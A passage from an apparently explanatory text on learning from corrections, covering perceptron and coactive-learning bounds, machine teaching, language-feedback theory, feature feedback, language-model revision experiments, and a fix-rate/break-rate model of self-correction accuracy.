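where L adds up, over the corrected cases, how far the scores under u fall short of the margin, measured in multiples of γ. If the manager once wrongly rejects a letter that mentions both an injury and a lawyer, L is 4 and the bound rises from 9 to 25.

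### When no weights satisfy every correction

Now suppose the company sends letters that mention both an injury and a lawyer straight to its legal department, so the manager should no longer get them. The first three corrections are the same as before and bring the weights to (1, 1, 1). The letter that mentions both then scores 3 when it should score below zero. The correction subtracts (1, 1, 1), which returns the weights to (0, 0, 0). Every later pass repeats the same four corrections.

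No weights could have worked. The scores of the injury-only and lawyer-only letters add up to twice the first weight, and so do the scores of the "neither" and "both" letters. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, which is impossible because they are equal.

The perceptron cycling theorem covers all such cases. According to *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (Harks, 2026), Minsky and Papert published an argument for the theorem, and Block and Levin found a gap in it and supplied a rigorous proof. If no weights satisfy every case, the corrections can go on forever, but the length of the weight vector never exceeds its starting length plus a constant that depends only on the set of possible corrections. The sum of all the corrections equals the final weights minus the starting weights, so the average of T corrections shrinks toward zero in proportion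 to 1/T. In the example, the four corrections in each pass add up to zero.

Despite the theorem's name, the weights may never repeat exactly. They must eventually repeat if every input is a whole number and the cases come in a fixed order, because only finitely many whole-number settings are within the limit.

As with the rule about quoted swear words, every correction in this cycle was accurate, but the learner could not represent the intended rule. If each letter gets a fourth number, the injury entry multiplied by the lawyer entry, the same four letters need one correction each and the weights settle at (0, 0, 0, −4). The margin is now 1 and R is 2, so the bound is 4 corrections, exactly the number the learner needs.

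If the company can't add an input, it matters which weights it keeps. After the third correction, the assistant handles three of the four letters correctly, the most possible with three weights. After the fourth, every score is zero and that progress is lost. Mohri and Rostamizadeh describe a rule for choosing among all the weight settings in a run. It favors the setting with the lowest error rate on the cases that came after it, with a penalty if there were few of them.

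A loop of corrections can end even when each correction damages another requirement. Suppose there are two quality scores, and each correction raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 0.5. Both scores start at 0 and must reach 1, and the corrector always raises the lower score. The scores go to (1, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (1.5, 0) and then (1, 1), where the loop ends. If each correction lowered the other score by 1.5 instead, the total would fall every time, so the loop would never end.

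Harks proves that this kind of loop ends for any number of dials if the matrix G of their effects satisfies x·Gx > 0 for every nonzero x. The loop still ends if the corrector makes limited errors in judging which score is worst, provided the test for stopping uses the true scores.

### Corrections that are only an improvement

The perceptron's corrector supplies the right answer, but people who edit a draft often stop once it is good enough, and someone who picks a better search result may never see the best one. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) develops a theory for this weaker kind of correction. In each round t, the learner receives a context x (such as a complaint) and shows an answer y. The user returns a somewhat better answer ȳ. The learner never finds out how good either answer is.

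The standard measure of success here is regret, the value lost by showing y instead of the best possible answer y*. If U(x, y) is the value of an answer to the user, the average regret over T rounds is

REG = (1/T) Σ [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)]

A correction is α-informative if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap:

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y*) − U(x, y)]

For example, if the assistant's summary is worth 60 points and the best one is worth 100, an edited version worth 70 closes a quarter of the gap, so α is 0.25.

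Their learner, the preference perceptron, describes each answer by a list of numbers φ(x, y) of length at most R. It shows the answer with the highest score under its current weights, then updates:

w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

They assume that the true value is also a weighted sum, U = w\*·φ, for some weights w\* that the learner doesn't know. The proof then follows the same plan as the perceptron's. The shown answer had the highest score, so the update can't point in the same direction as w, and its length is at most 2R. Starting from zero, ‖w‖ is therefore at most 2R√T after T rounds. Meanwhile each update adds exactly U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) to w·w\*, so the user's improvements add up to at most 2R‖w\*‖√T. The total regret is at most 1/α times the total improvement. Dividing by T gives

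REG ≤ 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T)

If a user closes only a quarter of the gap each time, the bound on average regret is four times as high as it is for a user who always supplies the best answer, and the learner needs sixteen times as many rounds to reach the same bound. The learner doesn't have to know α, the fraction of the gap the user closes. Average regret tends to zero, but total regret can keep growing with √T, so the bound does not guarantee that the corrections will ever stop.

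Some corrections make an answer worse. To allow for this, Shivaswamy and Joachims give each round a slack ξ, the number of points by which the correction falls short of being α-informative. The slack adds (1/αT) Σ ξ to the bound. This term shrinks toward zero as T grows if only a few corrections are bad, but it persists if bad corrections keep coming. With α at 0.25 and an average slack of 2 points, the bound never drops below 8 points. The bound also grows if the learner saves up corrections and updates only every k rounds. This multiplies the main term by √k, so updating every hundred rounds makes that term ten times as large.

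No learner can beat the 1/√T rate in general. The worst case that Shivaswamy and Joachims construct has T contexts with nothing in common and two possible answers to each. Every answer the learner gives is wrong, and is worse than the best answer by 2/√T. The user always replies with the best answer, so α is 1, but a correction about one context doesn't help with the next.

To check whether real users give informative feedback, they reanalyzed searches by 16 students who had each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list, then compared the new order with the original using relevance rankings from five assessors. The new order was better for about 60% of the queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The feedback was also accurate for students whose results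 the experimenters had secretly reversed.

Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, count the expert's edits instead of the lost value. They assume that every edit improves the solution by at least κ, since an expert won't bother with smaller gains. If the learner also scales each update by the number of edits the expert made, the total number of edits over the whole run is at most

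(2R‖w\*‖/κ)²

This limit does not grow with T, so the corrections eventually stop. The smallest improvement worth making serves as the margin.

That guarantee requires the learner to see everything the expert judges by. In some of their route-planning tests, only the expert could see one feature, so no weights could bring the number of edits to zero. They also tried updates large enough to correct the latest mistake completely. These did worse overall than the perceptron's fixed steps, and one explanation they offer is that such updates overreact to noise.

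Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, extend the idea to language models. They assume that edits tend to favor better answers, and that a user editing any draft has at least probability g of producing the best answer in one edit. Each edit then multiplies the distance between the distribution of answers and the ideal one by at most 1 − g. At g = 0.2, ten edits in a row would leave at most 11% of the original distance. Training on text that has been edited only once can leave much more of it.

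They tested this on summaries with simulated users, who were themselves language models. One kind of user applied every item on a hidden list of preferences, and the other applied only some of them each time. Fine-tuning on the complete edits cut later editing from 0.95 to 0.54 edits per word of the draft. Fine-tuning on the partial edits cut it only to 0.93, although that figure varied a lot between runs. The partial edits were more useful as comparisons than as examples to copy. Training only on the fact that the edited version was better than the draft lowered the figure to 0.83, and combining both kinds of training lowered it to 0.36.

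### Choosing the next example by looking inside the learner

A coactive user responds to whatever the learner shows. A teacher who knows the target weights w\* and can see the current weights w can do better by choosing each case to suit the learner's present state. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, study a learner that takes a step of size η down the gradient g of its error on each example. (The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights raises the error fastest.) After one step, its squared distance from the target is

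‖w − w\*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η (w − w\*)·g

The teacher picks the example that makes this smallest. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example and (w − w\*)·g its usefulness. Gradients are usually large at first, so the teacher starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones as the learner gets closer.

A learner with a single weight shows why difficulty counts against an example. Suppose it predicts wx, the right answer is w\*x, and its loss is half the squared difference. Each example then multiplies the remaining error in w by 1 − ηx². With η = 0.1, an example with x = 1 leaves 90% of the error and one with x = 2 leaves 60%. An example with x = 5 has a correct label but makes w overshoot w\*, leaving an error 1.5 times as large in the opposite direction.

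If the teacher can use only values of x up to 2, repeating x = 2 ten times leaves 0.6% of the original error. The error falls exponentially, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes the same number of extra examples. With random examples, the squared error of an ordinary gradient learner typically falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many examples in total.

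Liu and colleagues prove that the exponential rate holds for several common error measures if the teacher can construct an example that points along the remaining error w − w\* and is sized so that the update doesn't overshoot. If the teacher has to choose from a fixed pool of examples, the pool must cover enough directions, and teaching is slower when the coverage is worse. For instance, if no letter in the pool mentions a hazard, the teacher can't correct how the assistant handles hazards.

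In their tests on artificial data, the teacher's sequence also beat ordinary training on the same selected examples, so the order contributed to the gain. Choosing the best example at each step does not guarantee the best sequence overall. The proof that learning from this teacher is never slower than learning from random examples needs a further condition on the error measure and the examples.

### When the teacher cannot see inside

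Someone correcting a commercial language model sees only its answers. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the usefulness term with the learner's error on a case minus the target's error on the same case, which the teacher can compute from outputs alone. For the error measures they study, this difference never exceeds the true usefulness but can be far below it, and the substitute worked poorly in one of their tests.

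In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, a follow-up by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), the teacher gives the learner exams. If a linear learner with d weights reports its exact scores, the teacher can recover the weights, in its own representation, from d well-chosen questions and again teach at the exponential rate. If the learner reports only "yes" or "no", the number of questions grows roughly with d², and the teacher must also know the length of the weight vector. If the teacher must also choose from a fixed pool of examples, the exponential rate is no longer guaranteed. Less accurate exams need fewer questions but can slow the teaching to the 1/t rate.

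A learner that forgets needs to be tested repeatedly. If random changes disturb its weights after each step, a teacher who knows only the starting weights loses track of the current ones, and the learner no longer improves at an exponential rate. Regular questions restore that rate. *Unlearn What You Have Learned* (Zhou, Nelakurthi and He, 2018) applies a similar idea to people whose memory of earlier examples fades. Its program asks for the person's answer before revealing the right one, and uses that answer to update its estimate of what the person currently believes.

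Later work removes other restrictions. In *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (2021), the teacher speeds up learning by changing the labels, and one version works without the learner's ideal weights. *Iterative Teaching by Data Hallucination* (2022) generates new examples to suit the learner's state and extends the approach to neural networks whose internals the teacher can't access. In *Nonparametric Iterative Machine Teaching* (2023), Zhang, Cao and colleagues cover target functions without a fixed set of parameters and find that choosing the best next example still takes fewer rounds than choosing at random.

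*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to the type of network behind language models, although its analysis focuses on a single layer. The teacher picks the examples on which the model's output is farthest from the desired one, which requires no access to the weights. This reduced the time needed to fine-tune language models by 13%, with no loss of accuracy. The reduction is useful but much smaller than an exponential speed-up. The selection rule also depends on clean labels, because a mislabeled example appears to have a large error as long as the model answers it correctly.

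## Choosing what to say in a correction

Someone who corrects a language model often can't choose which case comes up, but they can choose what to say about it. If the model's summary of a customer's letter is wrong, for example, "this is wrong", "the second sentence is wrong" and "leave out the customer's name" may all be valid corrections, though some help much more than others.

A correction is informative to the extent that it rules out behaviors the learner still considers possible and that would lead to different outcomes. Suppose the ten-rule assistant still regards all 1,024 behaviors as equally likely, and its first summary shows a setting for every rule. If the manager replies only that the summary is wrong, the assistant can rule out only the behavior with exactly those ten settings. If the manager replies that the customer's name should not be there, 512 behaviors remain. If the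 manager adds that everything else is fine, only one remains. Measured as log₂(candidates before / candidates after), the information in the three replies is about 0.001 bits, 1 bit and 10 bits.

The count can mislead if some of the behaviors are the same in practice. If none of the company's customers ever swear, a correction that settles rule 8 also halves the candidate set, but it won't change any summaries.

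### Measuring the value of feedback in words

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) turn this principle into a theory in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In each round, the learner takes an action, such as writing a summary, and receives feedback in words. The action also has a numerical reward, which the learner never sees. A hypothesis is a text that describes what is wanted in enough detail to determine the reward and feedback for every action.

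The learner uses a hypothesis verifier to check hypotheses against feedback. The verifier takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if the three are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they are not. For example, suppose the hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The learner calls heads and hears that the call was correct. A coin that never lands heads could not have produced this, so that hypothesis gets a penalty of 1. The other two get 0 because the feedback doesn't contradict them. If the learner also heard that the coin favors tails, it could rule out 0.5 as well, leaving only 0.1.

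The theory rests on three assumptions:

1. The true hypothesis is among those the learner considers, and the learner can work out how good any action would be under any hypothesis.
2. The learner has a hypothesis verifier.
3. The feedback is unbiased, in the sense that no other hypothesis fits it better on average than the true one.

The first assumption fails when the target is missing from the list, as the rule about quoted swear words was, and the third fails when the manager keeps the same misunderstanding. Occasional misreadings do less harm, as long as they don't consistently favor a false hypothesis.

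To measure how hard a problem is under a given kind of feedback, Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension. Imagine the learner trying one action after another. A new action can still be a surprise if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but disagree about the reward of the new one. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every action could still be a surprise. More exactly, a new action a extends the sequence if there are hypotheses η and η′ for which

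Σ (expected penalty of η − lowest expected penalty of any hypothesis) ≤ ε², yet |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| > ε

The sum runs over the earlier actions, with feedback generated as if η′ were true. The reward of a under η is r_η(a), and ε sets how large a disagreement must be to count. Disagreements that never affect the reward don't count, including those in the example of the customers who never swear.

Their main example is a learner that has to find a fixed sequence of correct steps, as in a mathematical solution. With 10 options at each of 5 steps there are 100,000 possible sequences, and only one earns a reward. Suppose the right options are 7, 3, 1, 9, 4 and the learner tries 7, 3, 5, 9, 4:

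| Feedback | Sequences still possible | Difficulty for S options and L steps | Difficulty for 10 options and 5 steps | Most failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 99,999 | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| "The first error is at step 3" | 900 | S × L | 50 | 45 |
| "Step 3 should be 1" | 100 | L | 5 | 5 |
| All five correct steps | 1 | constant | constant | 1 |

Each difficulty equals the transfer eluder dimension, up to a constant factor. The number of failed attempts is the maximum for a learner that remembers every reply and never repeats a refuted choice.

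Knowing where the first error is helps so much because the learner can get step 1 right before it searches for step 2. The number of possibilities it may have to try is then the sum of the options at each step rather than their product. When the correction also gives the right option, the number of options no longer matters, just as the number of departments no longer mattered once the correction named the right one.

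Marking every wrong step at once would also help. The learner could then test a new option at each unsettled step in every attempt, and would fail at most 9 times instead of 45. If each step has only two options, marking a step wrong also reveals the right option. Xu and colleagues show this with a hidden string of L zeros and ones. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" may need 2^L attempts, but with a verdict on every digit the dimension is 1. The ten-rule assistant is such a string with L = 10, which is why "only the name is wrong" was so informative.

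A full demonstration works so well in this example because the learner needs the same five steps every time. A correct summary of the kettle letter gives the learner everything it needs for that letter, but it doesn't show what to do with swear words if the letter contains none.

Xu and colleagues also prove that if feedback separates hypotheses at least as well as rewards would, learning from it is no harder, as measured by this dimension, than learning from rewards. But the dimension can overstate the difficulty. It may be infinite when the feedback reveals the best action but nothing about the rewards of the other actions, even though the learner only has to take the action revealed.

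### How HELiX uses the feedback

HELiX is the algorithm that Xu and colleagues built on this theory. In each round it goes through these steps:

1. It keeps the hypotheses whose average penalty so far is close to the lowest.
2. If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action.
3. Otherwise it finds the hypothesis and action that together promise the highest reward, and takes that action.

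The optimism in the last step is useful because the learner collects a high reward if the promising hypothesis is true, and otherwise gets feedback that may help eliminate it. The check for agreement stops exploration once the remaining hypotheses differ only in ways that don't affect the choice.

HELiX never calculates the transfer eluder dimension, but the dimension appears in its guarantee. Over T rounds, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action is at most of order

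T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Here d is the dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The average loss per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many rounds. For some verifiers, such as one that measures squared error, the bound on the total improves to order √T. Better feedback lowers d. Moving from 50 to 5, as in the example, cuts the bound by a factor of about three.

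The theoretical algorithm searches through every hypothesis, which is impossible with free text. Xu and colleagues approximated it by having Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 propose three hypotheses and an action for each, then score every action under every hypothesis. They compared this with the same model proposing one hypothesis and one action per turn.

They used two games. In Battleship, the player had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships and heard after each shot whether it had hit, and which ship. In Minesweeper, the player had 20 moves to uncover the safe squares of a grid without touching a mine. A hidden score tracked progress, with half a point for hitting a ship without sinking it and 0.2 points for uncovering a safe square. HELiX collected more reward than the baseline in both games, by a large margin in Minesweeper. It also did better than a version without the check for agreement:

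| Game | Baseline tokens | HELiX tokens | HELiX without the check for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship | 698,873 | 2,812,856 (4.02 times) | 3,151,173 (4.51 times) |
| Minesweeper | 553,389 | 2,064,156 (3.73 times) | 2,538,838 (4.59 times) |

The researchers checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's proposals in about 96% of the steps, so the third assumption seems to have held fairly well.

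The baseline had only about a quarter as many tokens as HELiX, and the comparison doesn't show how it would have done with as many. The games are evidence for considering several hypotheses at once, but both players received the same feedback, so the games don't test whether more informative feedback speeds up a language model's learning.

### Naming the difference between two cases

An explanation can be useful without describing the whole target. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a correction that names one difference between two cases. In the paper's example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse the learner has already seen. The teacher replies that a seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. This feature only has to separate the group that contains seahorses from the group that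 contains horses. It would be a poor definition of a fish, since plenty of mammals live in water too.

The learner keeps a list of remembered cases, each with a label and a rule for recognizing others of its kind. If a rule wrongly covers a new case, the learner adds the condition that the named feature must be absent, so the rule for horses now excludes anything that lives in water. If no rule covers the case and the default answer is wrong, the learner starts a new rule from the named feature. Every mistake therefore adds exactly one condition to the list.

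Suppose the cases fall into m groups, each with a single label, and any two groups with different labels have a single feature that separates them. The learner never has more than one rule per group, and each rule needs at most m conditions, so the learner can make at most m² mistakes. With five groups the limit is 25, however many features the cases have. If the teacher mentions only k different features, the limit falls to km.

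Dasgupta and colleagues tried the method on 101 animals in seven classes, described by 21 yes-or-no features. In the run they report, the learner made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. The program acting as teacher chose at random among the features that distinguished the two animals, and a person would probably have chosen better ones.

Real categories have exceptions, such as the platypus, and *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows for a limited number of them. Its learner changes a rule only after the same feature has come up several times. For five groups, the bound is 30 mistakes if there are no exceptions and 84 if there are two that don't share a misleading feature. The paper also proves that no learner can guarantee a mistake bound of lower order than m², even when the teacher makes no errors. *Improved Robust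 Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) lowers the bounds for teachers who do make errors. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) is the first systematic study of the protocol in a general framework.

A near miss gives similar information without naming anything. It is a pair of cases that differ in only one respect, where the corrector prefers one to the other. Suppose the manager has time to look at two summaries. If the manager marks two unrelated summaries as wrong, one about a kettle and one about a late parcel, the assistant can rule out at most two of its 1,024 behaviors. If the manager instead compares the kettle summary with an otherwise identical copy that leaves out the customer's name, and says the copy is better, the comparison settles rule 3 and leaves 512 behaviors, though the copy may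 still have other faults.

This works only if the contrast is narrow. If the copy also quoted the customer, dropped the order number and opened with the hazard, the assistant couldn't tell which change the manager liked. Even a careful pair differs in unplanned ways, since removing a name can alter a sentence's rhythm or length. Naming the feature prevents the assistant from drawing the wrong lesson from those differences.

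### When detail helps a language model

In some experiments on language models, telling the model what is missing greatly improves the results, but in others, detailed feedback does little better than the word "wrong".

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, 9.9 on average. A model gave a first answer and could then revise it up to four times. In one condition it received no feedback and had to decide for itself what to improve, or whether to stop. In the other, each new request listed the requirements that its last answer had failed. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every requirement on the list. These are the percentages that passed for six of the models:

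| Model | First answer | Last revision, no feedback | Last revision, failed requirements listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points overall without feedback, although a few gained more in particular fields. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer raised its scores but did not make its later revisions much more productive.

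Lee and colleagues then gave two models the complete checklist without saying which requirements they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 4.6% to 48.2%. Pointing out the failed requirements added roughly another 20 points for each model, so most of the benefit came from stating the requirements. When the researchers disclosed only half of the checklist, models fixed the faults they were told about but struggled with the rest.

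These gains partly reflect how the researchers made the checklists. Most requirements came from reference answers, so a failed requirement could contain part of the solution, and GPT-4.1 used the same requirements for grading. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could have worked out the answer itself. It does show that models can use new information about the target, which is what matters when a company has preferences that nobody could guess from a customer's letter.

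In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose rules are fully known in advance. It had to combine four numbers to make 24, color the points of a graph so that no two connected points matched, or plan how to rearrange a set of blocks. A fourth task, Mystery Blocksworld, disguised the block puzzle with misleading names for its actions and objects. Each task had 100 problems, and a program that was always right checked every answer.

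For up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 received either the bare verdict that its answer was wrong, the first error, or a list of every error. In a separate condition it received no feedback at all. The researchers sent the original question again, without any record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Puzzle | One attempt | "Wrong" | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
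|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

With 100 problems per row, differences of a few points could easily be chance. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a reliable way to recognize a correct one. Fresh attempts also take less compute. In the feedback conditions, every prompt includes all the earlier attempts, so over 15 rounds the model processes 105 earlier attempts, counting repeats. Even 25 fresh attempts would avoid most of that computation.

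If GPT-4 had the same 16% chance of coloring each graph correctly, it would solve about 93% of them within 15 attempts each. It actually solved 40%, so there must be many graphs that it almost never colors correctly, however often it tries.

The detail added so little partly because it contained nothing new about the target. The prompt already listed every connection in the graph, so reporting that points 1 and 3 were connected but both red only saved the model from having to check. In terms of candidate sets, the puzzle statement had already ruled out every coloring with that fault. The checklists in RefineBench, by contrast, supplied requirements that may have been new to the model.

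An error report can also identify a problem without showing how to fix it. In graph coloring, if two connected points are both red, at least one must change, but the report doesn't show which one or what color it should be, and changing either may create a new clash elsewhere. A faulty step in a plan is often easier to fix, because the steps before it are known to work and the report includes the condition that the step failed to meet. That may be why reporting the first error raised the Blocksworld score from 60% to 87%.

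The disguised version shows that the content of a correction doesn't alone determine whether it helps. The puzzles have the same logical structure and the checker reports the same kinds of error, but more detailed reports didn't improve GPT-4's results. GPT-4's use of the reports depended on familiar words like "block" and "table". GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may get more out of such reports. Still, models differ widely in how well they act on exact, complete feedback, with success rates from 17.4% to 99.8% in the tests by Jiang and colleagues.

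### What each kind of correction costs

For the kettle summary, the manager could choose any of these:

| Correction | Example | Cost to the corrector | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | "This is wrong." | Reading the summary | The assistant changes the wrong thing |
| Locate | "The second sentence is wrong." | Finding the fault | The assistant finds the place but not the remedy |
| Explain | "Never include the customer's name." | Working out the rule and how far it applies | A mistaken rule spoils other summaries |
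| Rewrite | The same summary with the faults edited out | Editing time | The assistant copies changes that didn't matter |
| Demonstrate | A model summary written from scratch | The most writing | The letter doesn't bring out every rule |

A flag is the right choice when a program can supply it reliably and the model has a fair chance of succeeding on a new attempt. Running a test suite on fifteen versions of a function takes little effort, but a manager would need much longer to read fifteen summaries. The reading also won't help if every summary includes the customer's name because nobody has told the assistant to leave it out.

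Finding the remedy is often worth the extra effort. In the example with 10 options and 5 steps, suppose it takes c minutes to check an attempt and x more minutes to find the right option for a wrong step. In the worst case, a corrector who only points to the first error checks 46 attempts, including the final correct one, which takes 46c minutes. One who also gives the right option for the first error each time spends 6c + 5x minutes. Giving the right option saves time as long as x is less than 8c, so if a check takes one minute, the corrector can spend almost eight minutes looking for each right option and still finish sooner. The advantage would be smaller with a language model that starts with good guesses, because it would make fewer errors at each step.

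Explanations are most valuable for preferences that the model can't infer from the task and that apply to later cases. The manager should state how far the rule extends, and can add a pair of summaries that differ only in that respect. However, an error in a general rule affects every case the rule covers. This is a particular risk when the corrector is a model. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 criticize graph colorings, it often referred to connections that didn't exist. If a corrector isn't sure of the reason for a fault, it is better to give only the fault's location.

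Rewriting is natural for someone who needs a usable summary right away, but the model has to work out which edits were necessary. If the manager removes the name and also replaces "kettle" with "appliance", she can avoid confusion by adding a short note that only the first change matters. A demonstration has the same weakness, and it takes more work because the corrector also has to write the parts the model would have got right. A demonstration is better when the draft is so far off that a list of its faults would be longer than a good answer.

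Reporting all the known faults together usually makes sense. The theory supports this because a learner can work on several faults in the same round, and the models in RefineBench handled lists of failed requirements well. In the puzzles, listing every error gave slightly lower scores than giving only the first, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Reporting one fault at a time makes sense when the others depend on it. There's no point in correcting the wording of a sentence that has to be cut, or the later steps of a plan that fails at the second step.

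The manager should also say whether the list of faults is complete. Telling the ten-rule assistant that the name is the only fault gives it nine more bits of information than just pointing out that fault. But the manager has to check the other nine rules first, because the assistant will assume that any fault the manager missed is part of the target.

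## Measuring whether a round of revision fixes more than it breaks

Even an accurate, well-chosen correction can make an answer worse, because the model may also change parts that were already right. This happened to some of the repaired Python functions when the model had to keep revising. A round helps overall only if it fixes more answers than it breaks, which depends heavily on how many were right beforehand.

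### The two-rate model

Suppose the complaints assistant summarizes 1,000 letters and gets 700 of them right. A round of revision then fixes 30% of the wrong summaries and breaks 5% of the right ones. That makes 90 fixes and 35 breaks, so 755 summaries are now right. With accuracy A, fix rate c and break rate b,

next accuracy = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)c

The formula holds exactly for any single round, since every answer was either right or wrong beforehand. Using it to predict results several rounds ahead requires assuming that both rates stay the same.

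Accuracy then settles where breaks and fixes balance, which means Ab = (1 − A)c. Solving for A gives the limit

L = c / (c + b)

In the example this is 0.30/0.35, or 0.857. Subtracting L from both sides of the first formula shows that each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − b − c, so after t rounds

A_t = L + (1 − b − c)^t · (A_0 − L)

Here each round leaves 65% of the distance. The same loop improves a model that starts at 70% and harms one that starts at 95%:

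| Starting accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.755 | 0.791 | 0.814 | 0.829 | 0.839 | 0.857 |
| 0.950 | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.868 | 0.857 |

Accuracy can settle while individual answers keep changing. At the limit, each further round breaks about 43 of the 1,000 summaries and fixes about 43 others, so the summary of the kettle letter could be right in round 8 and wrong in round 9.

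### Predicting five rounds from one

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived these formulas and tested them on eight models and eight datasets, though not in every combination. They prompted each model to revise by just asking the question again. They estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from one round, then calculated the curve for five rounds, which closely matched the accuracy they measured.

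Yang and colleagues also varied the starting accuracy from 0% to 100% by choosing which first answers Llama 3 8B had to revise. The final accuracy was the same every time, as the formula predicts. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell round by round towards a limit below its starting point. So accuracy can approach the limit from above, although they call it an upper bound.

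In each round they showed the model only its latest answer, which gave it an advantage because earlier drafts could not influence the revision. Results might differ in a chat that keeps every draft and critique in view.

### The break-even rule

A round raises accuracy when (1 − A)c is greater than Ab, or equivalently when

c/b > A/(1 − A)

For a round to fix more answers than it breaks, the fix rate has to be more than 3 times the break rate at 75% accuracy, more than 9 times at 90%, and more than 19 times at 95%, because at 95% there are 19 right answers to break for every wrong one to fix. The example loop's fix rate is 6 times its break rate, which is enough only when accuracy is below 85.7%. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that at 95% accuracy, even a 100% fix rate can't make up for a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

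A strong model can lose accuracy in a round that would help a weaker one, because it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to break. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without giving them any new information. Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both fixed 35.0% of their errors. The 8B model started at 17.4% accuracy, so it gained 25.5 points even though it broke 19.1% of its right answers. The 70B model started at 89.3% and lost 1.1 points, even though it broke only 5.4% of its right answers.

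The small model's gain probably reflects its poor first answers more than its ability to revise. Its starting accuracy was 17.4%, whereas the older Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on GSM8K at the first attempt in another test, which suggests that the first prompt worked badly for the small model.

Reitich's own experiment shows how much can hide behind a net change. Two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then solved them again after seeing the other's worked solutions:

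| Model answering | Accuracy alone | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions | 83.8% | 32 of 81 (39.5%) | 114 of 419 (27.2%) | 67.4% |
| Mistral, shown Llama 3.2's solutions | 34.6% | 263 of 327 (80.4%) | 10 of 173 (5.8%) | 85.2% |

To gain accuracy, Llama 3.2 needed a fix rate more than 5.2 times its break rate, but its ratio was only 1.5. Reversing the roles turned the loss into a large gain, partly because Mistral was now reading the work of a much better solver. Starting accuracy also mattered, since even with Llama 3.2's poor rates, a model that started at 34.6% would have gained about 16 points.

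### A check that leaves right answers alone

If a perfect check accepts every right answer and the loop revises only the others, the break rate is zero and the limit is c/c, which is 1 for any fix rate c above zero. Each wrong answer gets another chance in every round, so the share still wrong after t rounds is (1 − A_0)(1 − c)^t. Even a fix rate of 10% would raise accuracy from 70% to 96% in 20 rounds. Yang and colleagues simulated such a check by using the answer key to protect every right answer, and accuracy climbed towards 100%.

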